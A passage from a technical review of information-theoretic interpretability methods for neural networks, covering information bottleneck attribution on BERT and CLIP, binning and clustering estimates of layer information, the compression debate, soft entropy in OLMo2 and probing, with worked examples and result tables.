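I(R;Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)).

The last term is never negative, so

E[KL(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))] ≥ I(R;Z),

and the gap between the two sides is exactly KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)). Jiang and colleagues print the gap with P and Q exchanged, but the resulting bound is the same.

When R is a single Gaussian number and λ is always 0.5, the mixture has half the variance of the reference distribution. The gap, KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)), is then 0.14 bits, since the bound is 0.64 bits and the true mutual information is 0.50 bits.

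The gap grows when numbers in the layer repeat each other. If two of them are always identical and both have λ = 0.5, the bound counts them separately and gives 1.28 bits, although only 0.79 bits pass through. This error always overstates how much the layer transmits.

### The score for one number

P(Z|R) and Q(Z) are both Gaussian, so their divergence has a simple formula. For a number with the value r, it is

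−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²(r − μ)²/σ² − 1] nats.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and r lies two standard deviations above its mean, so (r − μ)²/σ² = 4. The first term is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and half the bracket is (0.25 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.125. The score is therefore about 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. The table gives the score for other values of λ.

| λ | Score when r is at its mean (nats) | Score when r is two standard deviations away (nats) |
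|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 3.43 |
| 0.99 | 4.11 | 6.07 |
| 0.999 | 6.41 | 8.40 |

The score grows without limit as λ approaches 1, because a continuous number without noise can carry unlimited information. Each further tenfold reduction in 1 − λ adds about 2.3 nats. At the starting value α = 5, the average score is 5 nats per number. For a vector of 768 numbers, that is about 5,500 bits, far more than the 17 bits needed to identify a token. The score therefore measures how precisely the later layers receive a vector, and it can be much larger than the amount of information the vector contains about the text.

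The formula handles rescaled coordinates better than the input-noise estimate does. If a layer multiplies one coordinate of its hidden state by 100, that coordinate's mean and standard deviation also grow a hundredfold, so (r − μ)/σ and the score stay the same. The input-noise estimate changes because it uses one variance for the whole layer. But a layer that mixes coordinates can still change the bottleneck score, because the reference distribution treats the new coordinates as independent too.

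### Why one sentence's score is not mutual information

Mutual information is an average over inputs, so only the average score over all values of r bounds it. In the table, the score at λ = 0.5 is 0.32 nats for a typical r and 0.82 nats for an unusual one, although the mask lets through the same share of the signal. A word whose vector is unusual for the layer can therefore score higher than a common word with the same mask.

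The average would bound I(R;Z) for the network with the masks in place. Without noise, Z equals R, and the bound is infinite. The scores therefore measure how much information still passes from one layer to the next after a search for a mask that lets as little through as possible, not how much passes in the unmodified network. How much information the search removes depends on β and the number of steps.

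### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues describe the upper bound as a guarantee: if a part of the hidden layer scores zero, no information passes through it, so the network can make its prediction without information from that part. This holds only if the network still makes the same prediction with the noise added, which users have to check separately because the score alone does not show it. When Schulz and colleagues set β very high, the mask removed everything, and the whole image scored about zero, but the probability of the correct class also fell to zero.

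In practice, scores also get close to zero but never reach it, because a λ of the form 1/(1 + e^(−α)) is always positive. At λ = 0.1, the average score is only 0.02 bits per number, but this adds up to 17 bits over 768 numbers, again enough to single out a token. The 17 bits is an upper bound, and the true figure would be about 7 bits if the numbers were independent Gaussians. Still, a researcher should add up the scores over a whole vector before treating a position as empty.

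The unmodified network may still use a part that scores exactly zero, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is redundancy. Suppose a classifier reading "very funny and very charming" counts 3 points of evidence for each adjective and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.998 with both adjectives and 0.95 with either one alone. A mask can let through less information by replacing "charming" with noise, so "charming" scores zero although the unmodified network gives it the same weight as "funny". Another run might keep "charming" and drop "funny". Each result is correct by itself, but combining them to drop both adjectives would lower the probability to 0.5.

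Evidence against the target label can also score zero. In "The plot is dull, but it is very funny", suppose "funny" counts 3 points for "positive" and "dull" counts 2 points against it. The unmodified classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.73. Replacing "dull" with neutral noise raises this to 0.95 and lets less information through, so both terms of the loss fall. "Dull" then scores zero, although it has a large effect on the original prediction.

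The accuracy of ResNet-50, one of the two image networks Schulz and colleagues tested, shows how common such removals are. Without noise, it labelled 76.0 per cent of images correctly. In the table, k is the number of values in the hidden layer.

| β | Accuracy with a mask fitted to each image | Accuracy with a predicted mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
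| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

The fitted masks make the network far more accurate than it is without them because the optimisation uses the correct label. It removes evidence against that label, including evidence that led the original network to a wrong answer. A fitted mask can therefore give a convincing-looking explanation of a prediction the network never made. Using the network's own prediction as the target would avoid this, but the mask would still hide evidence against that prediction. The second network isn't given the label when it predicts a mask for a new image, and its masks don't raise the accuracy at any of these settings.

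Another approach is to build the bottleneck into the network before training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), which restricts the flow of information in image networks, points out that researchers can then analyse a network under the conditions in which it learned. But this requires training a new model, so the approach can't be used to explain one that's already trained.

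### The degradation test

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real network, so researchers usually test attribution methods by damaging the input. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test on BERT as follows.

1. Score every token in a text and sort the tokens from highest to lowest.
2. Remove the highest-scoring tokens.
3. Give the shortened text to the original BERT, without the bottleneck, and record the probability of the target label.
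4. Remove more tokens and repeat until none are left.

They average the probabilities over all the texts in a dataset. A steep fall in this average suggests that the method has found tokens the prediction depends on. No noise is present at this stage, so a large β cannot lower the probability directly.

Schulz and colleagues removed square tiles from images, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant. Removing the most relevant tiles first rewards a method for finding whatever disrupts the network quickly, which need not be meaningful content, while the reverse order rewards it for finding regions that are enough for the correct classification. Their overall measure is the area between the two resulting curves.

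For ResNet-50 and tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, bottleneck attribution reached 0.572 at β = 10/k, compared with 0.565 for the best of the older methods and 0 for random scores. For larger tiles, the older method was slightly ahead, at 0.577 compared with 0.571. The difference was much clearer in the share of highest-scoring pixels that lay inside a box people had drawn around the object, which averaged 62.0 per cent for bottleneck attribution and 46.8 per cent for the best older method. The scores also depended on what the network had learned. Randomising its last layer changed the bottleneck maps considerably, whereas maps from layer-wise relevance propagation stayed similar even after much of the network had been randomised.

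The text test only takes words in order from highest score to lowest, so it doesn't check the guarantee, which concerns low-scoring parts. A more direct test would remove the lowest-scoring words first and record how many can be removed before the prediction changes.

A more general weakness of degradation is that a model may lose confidence because it has never seen text like the damaged input. A text with a tenth of its words missing, for example, is often ungrammatical. One remedy is to retrain the model on the damaged inputs, but this takes a new round of training for each method and each level of damage.

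### Results on BERT

Jiang and colleagues adapted BERT to four datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, and AG News contains news items sorted by topic. MNLI and RTE contain pairs of texts, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first. MNLI pairs are "matched" if they come from the same genres as the training data and "mismatched" otherwise. The table shows how far the probability of the target label fell when they removed the top 11 per cent of tokens.

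| Dataset | Random scores | LIME | Integrated gradients | Bottleneck attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| RTE | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

Bottleneck attribution scored highest on IMDB, MNLI and RTE. The differences on IMDB and MNLI are large, and each test set has thousands of texts. On RTE, the lead over integrated gradients is only 0.016, with 277 examples. On AG News, bottleneck attribution scored below the two other methods. All the figures there are small, probably because a news item contains many words that give away its topic, so removing a tenth of them has little effect.

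The comparison is somewhat uneven. Limited graphics-card memory restricted LIME to 100 altered versions of each text and integrated gradients to ten steps, and both methods usually become more accurate with more versions or steps. Bottleneck attribution took about 10 hours for 25,000 texts, compared with 2 hours for integrated gradients, so integrated gradients could have used more steps in the same total time.

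### The choice of layer and β

For the main comparison, Jiang and colleagues put the bottleneck after layer 9 of BERT's 12 layers, or after layer 10 for RTE. They also tried every layer on 1,000 random IMDB test reviews. Earlier bottlenecks generally led to larger drops in probability in the degradation test, but layers 8 and 9 led to larger drops than even layer 1.

They suggest that the vectors after layer 1 still represent separate words, and that layers 8 and 9 hold a lot of information for the prediction. In support, they cite a study by Xin and colleagues in which BERT did almost as well when it stopped after layer 8 or 9 as when it used all its layers. But by the data-processing inequality, layer 5 must have at least as much information about the label as layer 9, so the explanation can't simply be that layer 9 has more. Layer 9 may hold the information in a form that the last three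 layers can use easily, or its positions may correspond better to the words that matter. The degradation test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the layer whose attribution map did best in degradation tests varied from image to image. Maps from different layers also highlighted different parts of an image for the same prediction. In a picture of a barrel on wheels, the second layer's map highlighted the barrel, the fifth layer's the top of the wheels and the eighth layer's the bottom of the wheels. The farther apart two layers were, the less similar their maps.

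The choice of β matters because the information term adds up hundreds of thousands of numbers, while the cross-entropy is a single number. Jiang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for most datasets and 10⁻⁴ for RTE. At 10⁻⁶ or below, the degradation curve looked like the one they got by using the raw hidden state as the score. With almost no penalty, λ stays high everywhere, so the mask no longer makes a difference. In the formula for a single number, positions then differ mainly in (r − μ)²/σ², which measures how unusual their vectors are.

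With the masks fitted for ResNet-50, raising β from 1/k to 100/k reduced the measured information by a factor of 13, so a statement such as "this region supplies 3 bits" is incomplete without the value of β.

### A position is not a word

Jiang and colleagues treat the score of a position in layer 9 as the score of the token at that position. In one review, "liked" and "intrigued" scored highest, and in a pair of contradictory sentences, "never" stood out from layer 7 onwards. The match with meaning is encouraging, but attention has already moved information between positions by these layers, so a position's score may partly reflect other tokens.

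Suppose a review contains "wasn't good", and an early layer copies the negation from "n't" into the vector at "good". If later layers use only that copy, a mask can replace the vector at "n't" with noise without changing the prediction. The position then scores zero, even though deleting "n't" from the review would turn the prediction from negative to positive. DeepNLPVis showed this kind of transfer in BERT. The guarantee therefore applies to a vector in a layer, and it applies to the word itself only if the word's information hasn't been copied to another position.

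The problem is worst at the end of the network. BERT's classifier normally reads only the vector at the classification marker, so a bottleneck after the last layer would give every real word a score of zero. In a decoder-only Transformer, only the last position would score above zero.

The correspondence between positions and words is better in earlier layers because each Transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, which can leave much of the original word in place. This may be why the scores from layer 9 still did well in the degradation test. The test is useful because it removes actual words, so it measures whether position scores work as word scores.

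### Scoring the input instead

Moving the bottleneck to the embeddings would solve the mixing problem, but it makes the bound much looser. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) moved the bottleneck from a deep layer towards the input for a picture of a broom, and the broom gradually disappeared from the map. They explain that independent Gaussians describe early layers poorly, so the method overestimates the information and the penalty makes it remove too much.

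Their alternative, InputIBA, first fits an ordinary mask at a deep layer. It then finds noise for the input that has nearly the same effect on that layer as the mask, using a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce samples that another cannot distinguish from real ones. Finally, it uses this noisy input as the reference distribution when fitting a mask to the input itself.

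With the new reference, the penalty measures only information beyond what the deep layer has already marked as relevant, so it no longer bounds the total information that passes. If the second stage lets a part of the input through completely, that part's penalty in the third stage is zero, whatever the final mask does.

Zhang and colleagues also tested InputIBA on text, using a four-layer LSTM trained on IMDB reviews. The ordinary bottleneck, applied at a hidden layer, scored all the words of an example review highly, which fits the way an LSTM mixes each word with the words before it. InputIBA picked out relevant words. It did better than the ordinary bottleneck in degradation tests on these reviews too, but Zhang and colleagues note that its extra stage takes more time.

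Hong and colleagues kept the bottleneck inside the network but used one mask for several layers. Each position has a single λ, which controls the noise there in every chosen layer, so a position that scores zero is unnecessary in all of them. They tested the method only on images. For text, it could help with negation, because noise from an early layer onwards would stop "n't" from passing its information to "good".

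### Image–text models

Several later variants are for CLIP, which has a Transformer for text and another network for images, and places matching captions and pictures close together. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) applies the method without labels. Its version, M2IB, scores a caption's words by searching for a mask that keeps the caption's vector similar to the picture's. M2IB uses a standard Gaussian as the reference distribution instead of one with the layer's own mean and variance. This brings back the problem of scale, because a layer with larger values then gets higher scores for the same mask.

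Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that M2IB's results vary between runs and depend strongly on β. They also point out that a KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show that a word makes the match worse. Their method, NIB, removes the noise and β. It scales the whole hidden state from full size down to zero and adds up the contribution of each number in it to the change in similarity. The contributions can be negative, and they sum to the total change.

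Zhu and colleagues substitute cosine similarity for the mutual information. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of information theory in multimodal models, therefore overstates what this total measures when it describes it as the mutual information lost. Shrinking a hidden state without adding noise is also reversible, so it loses no information until the scaling factor reaches zero. In effect, NIB is integrated gradients on a hidden layer, and its scores are not in bits.

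Zhu and colleagues compared methods on captions by keeping only the high-scoring words and measuring how much the similarity to the picture fell, where a smaller fall is better. On Conceptual Captions, a collection of pictures and captions from the web, the fall was 0.27 for NIB, 1.07 for a plain gradient score and 1.71 for M2IB. M2IB was also worse than the gradient score on the text of two other datasets, although it was far better on images.

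In a newer comparison, *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) rank the two bottleneck methods in the opposite order, reporting a fall of 0.90 for M2IB and 1.13 for NIB on captions from the same collection. Results for text therefore seem to depend heavily on the set-up, and neither method is clearly better.

Huang and colleagues also object that these methods produce an explanation even when the caption does not belong to the picture. Fitted masks for ResNet-50 had a similar problem, as they found support for the correct label even when the network had chosen another. Huang and colleagues' variant learns an uncertainty for each image-caption pair and gives less weight to fitting pairs that seem unreliable. In a test with altered captions, the overlap between the highlighted region and the object in the picture was 11.8 per cent for their method and 8.7 per cent for M2IB.

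### Noise and masks in recent language models

Recent work on large language models uses related ideas without the bound. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes how to learn masks for a model's internal parts, such as attention heads, instead of for words. In a test of how well the selected parts account for the model's behaviour, these masks scored 2.0 on average, compared with 1.2 for integrated gradients.

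*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the input-noise estimate. It adds noise to one word's embedding at a time and finds the largest amount that leaves the model's most likely next token unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to each word in turn and scores the word by how much the probability of the original next token falls. For "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", that token would be "basketball".

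They tested six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 9 billion parameters. The evaluation randomly masks parts of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's score. A result of zero means the method did no better than random scores. On short factual prompts like the one about LeBron James, Noiser averaged 1.81, and the best of nine other methods averaged 0.59. Noiser also had the highest average on prompts with a distracting sentence and on longer texts. The evaluation may favour Noiser somewhat, since both disturb embeddings directly.

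Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also tried giving each word the largest amount of noise it could take by itself without changing the prediction. This version averaged 1.17, slightly below the 1.21 for a random amount. This is probably because every word is then at the point where the prediction is about to change, so the falls in probability no longer separate important words from unimportant ones. The input-noise estimate instead uses the amount of noise a word can take as its score.

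## Estimating kept information over a whole corpus

The input-noise estimate and bottleneck attribution both score the words of one sentence. Other estimators run thousands of inputs through a network to produce one figure per layer, the average amount of information its hidden states carry about the input. They sort the hidden states into a limited number of groups, count how often each group occurs and compute an entropy from the counts. The size of the groups sets the resolution of the estimate and can determine whether a network appears to lose information.

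### Binning each neuron

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) studied networks small enough that they could count every case. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, so H(X) was 12 bits. The task was to give each pattern one of two labels. The networks had up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and their hidden neurons applied tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

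They divided this range into 30 equal intervals and replaced each neuron's value with the number of its interval. A layer of three neurons then has a code T such as (4, 17, 30), and inputs with the same code count as having the same hidden state. Since the input completely determines the code, H(T|X) is zero and

I(X;T) = H(T).

The estimate is 12 bits if all 4,096 patterns have different codes, and 1 bit if training sorts them into two equal-sized groups with one code per group.

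The estimates showed that during training, the layers first gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each training step from a small random batch of examples. They believed that compression was largely why the networks did not overfit to the peculiarities of their training examples.

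### How the bin width decides the answer

Suppose a neuron computes tanh(wx), and x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. For any nonzero weight w, the four inputs give four different outputs, so the exact mutual information is 2 bits. But the binned estimate depends on the weight and the number of intervals.

| Weight w | 30 intervals | 30,000 intervals | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
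| 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

At the smallest weight, the inputs 1 and 2 give values of about 0.01 and 0.02, which fall into the same interval. At the largest weight, both values are within 0.0001 of 1 and again fall into the same interval. If the weight grows during training, the estimate with 30 intervals rises and then falls, although the neuron never loses any information about its input.

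In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with different bin sizes. As the bins became narrower, the mutual-information estimates approached a constant 8.3 nats (12 bits), the entropy of the input. For almost any weights, a deterministic tanh network keeps all the information about a discrete input, much as the injectivity theorem establishes for decoder-only Transformers. If the input is continuous, the mutual information is infinite. The 2017 estimates therefore declined without any loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the decline measures clustering, because H(T) falls when the hidden states of different inputs move close enough to share bins.

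In wide layers, binning fails in the opposite way. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron of an MNIST network only two bins, yet almost all of 10,000 images had distinct codes, so the estimate stayed near ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, in every layer throughout training. Distances between hidden states showed that those for images of the same digit were moving closer together.

### The dispute over compression

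*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) challenged all three parts of the 2017 account: that networks in general go through a compression phase, that random training steps cause it, and that compression makes networks work well on new data.

They replaced tanh with the more common ReLU, max(0, x), and the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. ReLU has no upper limit, so large values do not end up close together near a maximum as they do with tanh. The result was the same in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they used a different estimator. They also trained tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness in the updates, and found similar compression. Tanh networks trained on only 30 per cent of the data compressed but still overfitted.

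One of their experiments supports a weaker version of the original idea, that a network can suppress information about irrelevant inputs without reducing its total information about the input. They trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while total information about the input showed no compression phase. The fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

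These experiments needed an assumption about resolution too. Saxe and colleagues point out that binning is roughly equivalent to adding noise to the hidden state, and that the network contains neither the noise nor the bins. Two networks that compute the same output can then have different scores. Goldfeld and colleagues removed this objection by making noise part of the network, both in training and in use, so that the mutual information is finite and can fall. With a noise level of 0.005, it fell in a tanh network because hidden states of the same class moved so close together that the noise blurred them. But when Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to keep neurons away from the ends of the tanh range, compression almost vanished and test accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without the constraint.

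*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defended the compression claim, using estimators that adapt to the hidden activity instead of bins fixed in advance. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, then studied networks whose values are discrete, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. All layers went through a fitting phase, and the output layer always compressed, but whether the hidden layers compressed depended on the activation function. Compression therefore occurs in some networks with limited precision, but training does not always produce it.

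### Clustering the vectors of single tokens

Binning is impractical for language models. With 30 intervals for each of 512 neurons, there are 30⁵¹² possible codes, and nearly every hidden state would have a code of its own. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, grouped whole vectors instead. They collected the vectors at 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in their data, and sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They then computed the mutual information between the token and its vector's cluster.

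If every cluster contains occurrences of only one token, the cluster number identifies the token and the estimate equals the token's entropy. The estimate falls when a layer places different tokens, such as "is" and "was", in the same clusters.

Voita and colleagues trained Transformers with the same architecture and data on three tasks:

- **Predicting the next token from left to right.** Information about the current token decreased from layer to layer.
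- **Translation.** Information in the part of the model that reads the source sentence decreased much less. Voita and colleagues suggest that the part that writes the translation needs to know the exact word.
- **Filling in masked tokens.** Information about the token at each position decreased at first but recovered in the top two layers.

The recovery is compatible with the data-processing inequality because each estimate covers only the vector at one position, which can receive information from other positions. In this test, the input token was also the token the model had to predict. Voita and colleagues therefore also looked at positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one. At those positions, information about the replacement decreased across the layers while information about the original increased. Likewise, the left-to-right model lost information about the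 current token as it gained information about the next. A low score for the current token in a late layer may therefore mean that the vector at that position now encodes a prediction, while other positions still hold the information about the input.

Clustering by itself makes the estimate too low, because the cluster number depends only on the vector and so cannot contain more information about the token than the vector does. Limited data canIntroduce the opposite error. A table of 1,000 tokens by 10,000 clusters has 10 million cells, twice the number of occurrences, so some tokens and clusters will seem related by chance, which raises the estimate. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are difficult, and they confirmed their main patterns with canonical correlation analysis, which measures how well a linear transformation can match one set of vectors to another.

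### Soft entropy

Clustering takes a lot of computation for large models. OLMo2 32B, an open language model, has 64 layers with vectors of 5,120 numbers, and its developers released about 150 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A researcher would have to cluster every layer of every checkpoint separately. Conklin and colleagues instead use soft entropy, which needs only one pass through the model. Conklin had introduced it in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) as a smooth version of binning and clustering.

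For one layer, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Divide each token's vector by its length, so that all vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Choose 100 reference points at random on the same sphere.
3. Compute the cosine between each vector and each reference point. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Divide the cosines by a small number ε, the temperature, and apply softmax, which turns them into 100 positive weights that add up to 1. The nearest reference points get the largest weights.
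5. Average the weights over all tokens in the sample, compute the entropy of this average, and divide it by log 100 so that it lies between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat step 5 for each label x, such as the token "funny", using only the vectors that have this label.

Averaging the results over all layers gives 𝓗(Z) for the whole sample and 𝓗(Z|x) for each label. The estimated information is

I(X;Z) = 𝓗(Z) − Σ P(x) 𝓗(Z|x).

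Suppose there are two reference points and two equally common tokens. Every vector for "funny" has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and every vector for "dull" has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The overall average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy for each token is 0.47 bits. The estimate is therefore 0.53 bits, but the exact value is 1 bit because each vector identifies its token with certainty.

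The temperature ε controls this blurring. A lower ε would make the weights more extreme and bring the estimate closer to 1 bit. Conklin and colleagues set ε to about 1/√(2d ln 100), where d is the dimension of the vectors, so that models with different d can be compared. For OLMo2 32B, this is about 0.0046. In that model, the cosine between a vector and a random reference point typically has a magnitude of about 0.014. If a vector's cosines with two reference points differ by that much, the closer point gets about 20 times the weight of the other.

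### Tokens, bigrams and trigrams

The full input at any position is all the text up to that point, and most long stretches of text occur only once in a sample. Conklin and colleagues therefore label the vector at each token with a short stretch of text ending there: the token alone, a bigram (the token and the one before it), a trigram or a quadgram. They use stretches of the same lengths after that token as labels for the output.

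Conklin and colleagues subtract the estimate for tokens from the estimate for bigrams to get the information that the previous token adds, and they do the same for longer stretches. They find that most of the information in the models concerns the last four tokens or fewer. But if a quadgram occurs only once in the sample, labelling a vector with the quadgram is the same as labelling it with its entire preceding text. Anything the vector encodes about earlier words then counts as information about the quadgram. This inflates the share of information attributed to local context, and Conklin and colleagues treat the quadgram figures as less reliable than the others.

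### OLMo2 during pre-training

Conklin and colleagues followed the OLMo2 models through pre-training, using 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text. They call the information about the input "complexity" and the information about the output "expressivity". In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity rose first. Complexity then fell as the model's improvement at predicting text slowed. During this second phase, expressivity held steady when the labels were single tokens but fell when they were trigrams or quadgrams. The two phases also appeared with 50 reference points instead of 100 and with two other datasets.

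The paper sees this as the pattern that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, appearing in a language model. Their 2017 networks classified 4,096 synthetic patterns, although the paper says they were trained on MNIST. The dispute over the earlier result also applies here, because the exact information about the prompt cannot fall in the kind of Transformer the paper studied.

The 32B model behaved like the 7B model, but the 1B model completed only the first phase, then oscillated and slowly moved away from the point where expressivity equals complexity. It also had more information about single tokens and less about context than the larger models. The amount of training data seems to matter as well as model size. Among the older Pythia models, the 1.4B model went through both phases, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared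 with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model.

Conklin and colleagues call a model optimally compressed when the ratio of expressivity to complexity is 1. They could not compute the true information bottleneck limit for these models, so they assumed that expressivity cannot exceed complexity. This holds if the input label covers the whole preceding text, but it can fail if the label is a single token. A vector that encoded the next token perfectly and nothing about the current one would have high expressivity and zero complexity, and Voita and colleagues' results show that vectors do shift from encoding the current token toward encoding the next. A ratio near 1 is therefore weaker evidence of optimal compression than the definition implies.

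### The correlation across 47 models

Conklin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.76 between performance on benchmarks and information in the hidden states, but this is information about which of two answers raters preferred, not about input words. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred by people or other raters, and measured how much information the hidden states contained about whether a text was the preferred or the rejected answer. This can be at most 1 bit because there are only two labels.

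They compared four measures with average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |
| Information about preferred and rejected answers | 0.76 |

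Models that kept less information about the current token tended to do better, but the relation is modest. Conklin and colleagues note that preference information may predict benchmark scores partly because the preferred answers in the dataset are often the more correct ones. A model whose hidden states separate good answers from bad ones should answer questions well. The models also come from only six families, and models in one family share much of their design and training, so the 47 cases are not independent.

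### How an injective model can score as compressed

Soft entropy can fall even when every prompt has its own hidden state, for several reasons.

- The entropy of 100 weights is at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which is less than the 17 bits it can take to identify a token. The highest token score that any of the models ended with was 0.15, which is about 1 bit.
- The method represents each vector by its cosines with 100 reference points. Two vectors that differ only in length, or only in directions perpendicular to all the reference points, get the same weights.
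- The labels cover only a few tokens, so context can hide information about the current token.

The prompts "very funny", "very dull", "not funny" and "not dull" illustrate the last effect. Each has a different hidden state. Suppose the states for the two prompts that begin with "very" lie on the left, the other two lie on the right, and an estimator has one bin for each side. The estimate is then 1 bit of information about the first word and 0 bits about the second, although each state identifies both words. If an earlier layer had instead separated "funny" from "dull", the estimate for the second word would have fallen from 1 bit to 0 between the layers without any loss of information. The fall would reflect a change in which differences between states are large enough for the bins to detect.

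Conklin and colleagues say they estimate entropy for a particular sample of text, not the true entropy of the hidden states, and that the estimates are useful for comparisons. On this reading, their results describe how models arrange the vectors of different tokens during training, but do not establish that the models have forgotten the words.

### Entropy from binary autoencoders

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measure how many bits it takes to approximately reconstruct a layer's hidden states. They train an autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Each code is a string of zeros and ones. Training penalises reconstruction error and the entropy of the code. It also penalises correlations between digits, because the method estimates the code's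 entropy by adding up the entropies of the individual digits, and any remaining dependence between them makes the total too high.

They tested the estimate on artificial vectors built from a known number of independent yes-or-no choices, and the result was close to that number. They then applied the method to Llama 3.2-1B with 262,144 texts, training a separate autoencoder for each layer and position they examined. The entropy stayed below 700 bits. It rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off, at a later position and a higher value in deeper layers.

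So deeper layers had more entropy, while Voita and colleagues found that deeper layers had less information about the current token. These findings are compatible because the autoencoder measures all variation between vectors at a position, including variation from what attention has brought in from earlier words. Its total cannot be used to tell which words the information is about.

In another test, Cho and colleagues put solved examples before a film review for the model to classify. Adding examples made the prompt longer but lowered the entropy of the last token's vector. They interpret this as the model removing information the task does not need. The measurement supports the narrower conclusion that these vectors became more alike across prompts.

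### What a probe can decode

One can instead measure how much information a particular kind of decoder can extract. If a probe predicts a property Y from a hidden state, its decodable information is the entropy H(Y) minus the probe's average cross-entropy on new examples. Apart from sampling error, this cannot exceed the mutual information between Y and the hidden state, but it can be much lower.

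Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each independently equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. The best such probe assigns a probability of one half in every case, which gives 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the coordinates, a linear probe on that layer can recover the full bit. Decodable information can therefore rise from one layer to the next, while the mutual information between the property and the full hidden state cannot.

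In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) used probes to compare several stages of three models that process images and text. They showed each model a picture of simple objects and asked whether it contained a particular one, such as a grey rubber cube. They then tried to decode details of the picture from the hidden states and from the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

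| Source for the probe | Accuracy for the object's colour | Average error in the number of background objects |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 1.78 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 84% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many logits | 85% | 0.84 |

If the eight possible colours are equally common, an accuracy of 85 per cent guarantees about 2 of the 3 bits needed to identify the colour. The low accuracy from the top two logits guarantees almost no information, although their exact values could in principle encode a lot.

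The choice of probe also changed the results. Fedzechkina and colleagues converted the hidden state of every layer into provisional scores for "Yes" and "No". A linear probe using Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on a set of ordinary photographs detected whether a person was in the picture with 75 per cent accuracy, while a small convolutional network using the same scores reached 90 per cent.

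## Finding the smallest set of words that suffices

Another group of methods uses the model's output instead of its hidden states. Researchers hide most of a text and look for the smallest set of words that still leads the model to the same decision. This set shows which words would be enough for the decision, but not how many bits of information about any word the hidden states keep.

### Sufficient, minimal and complete

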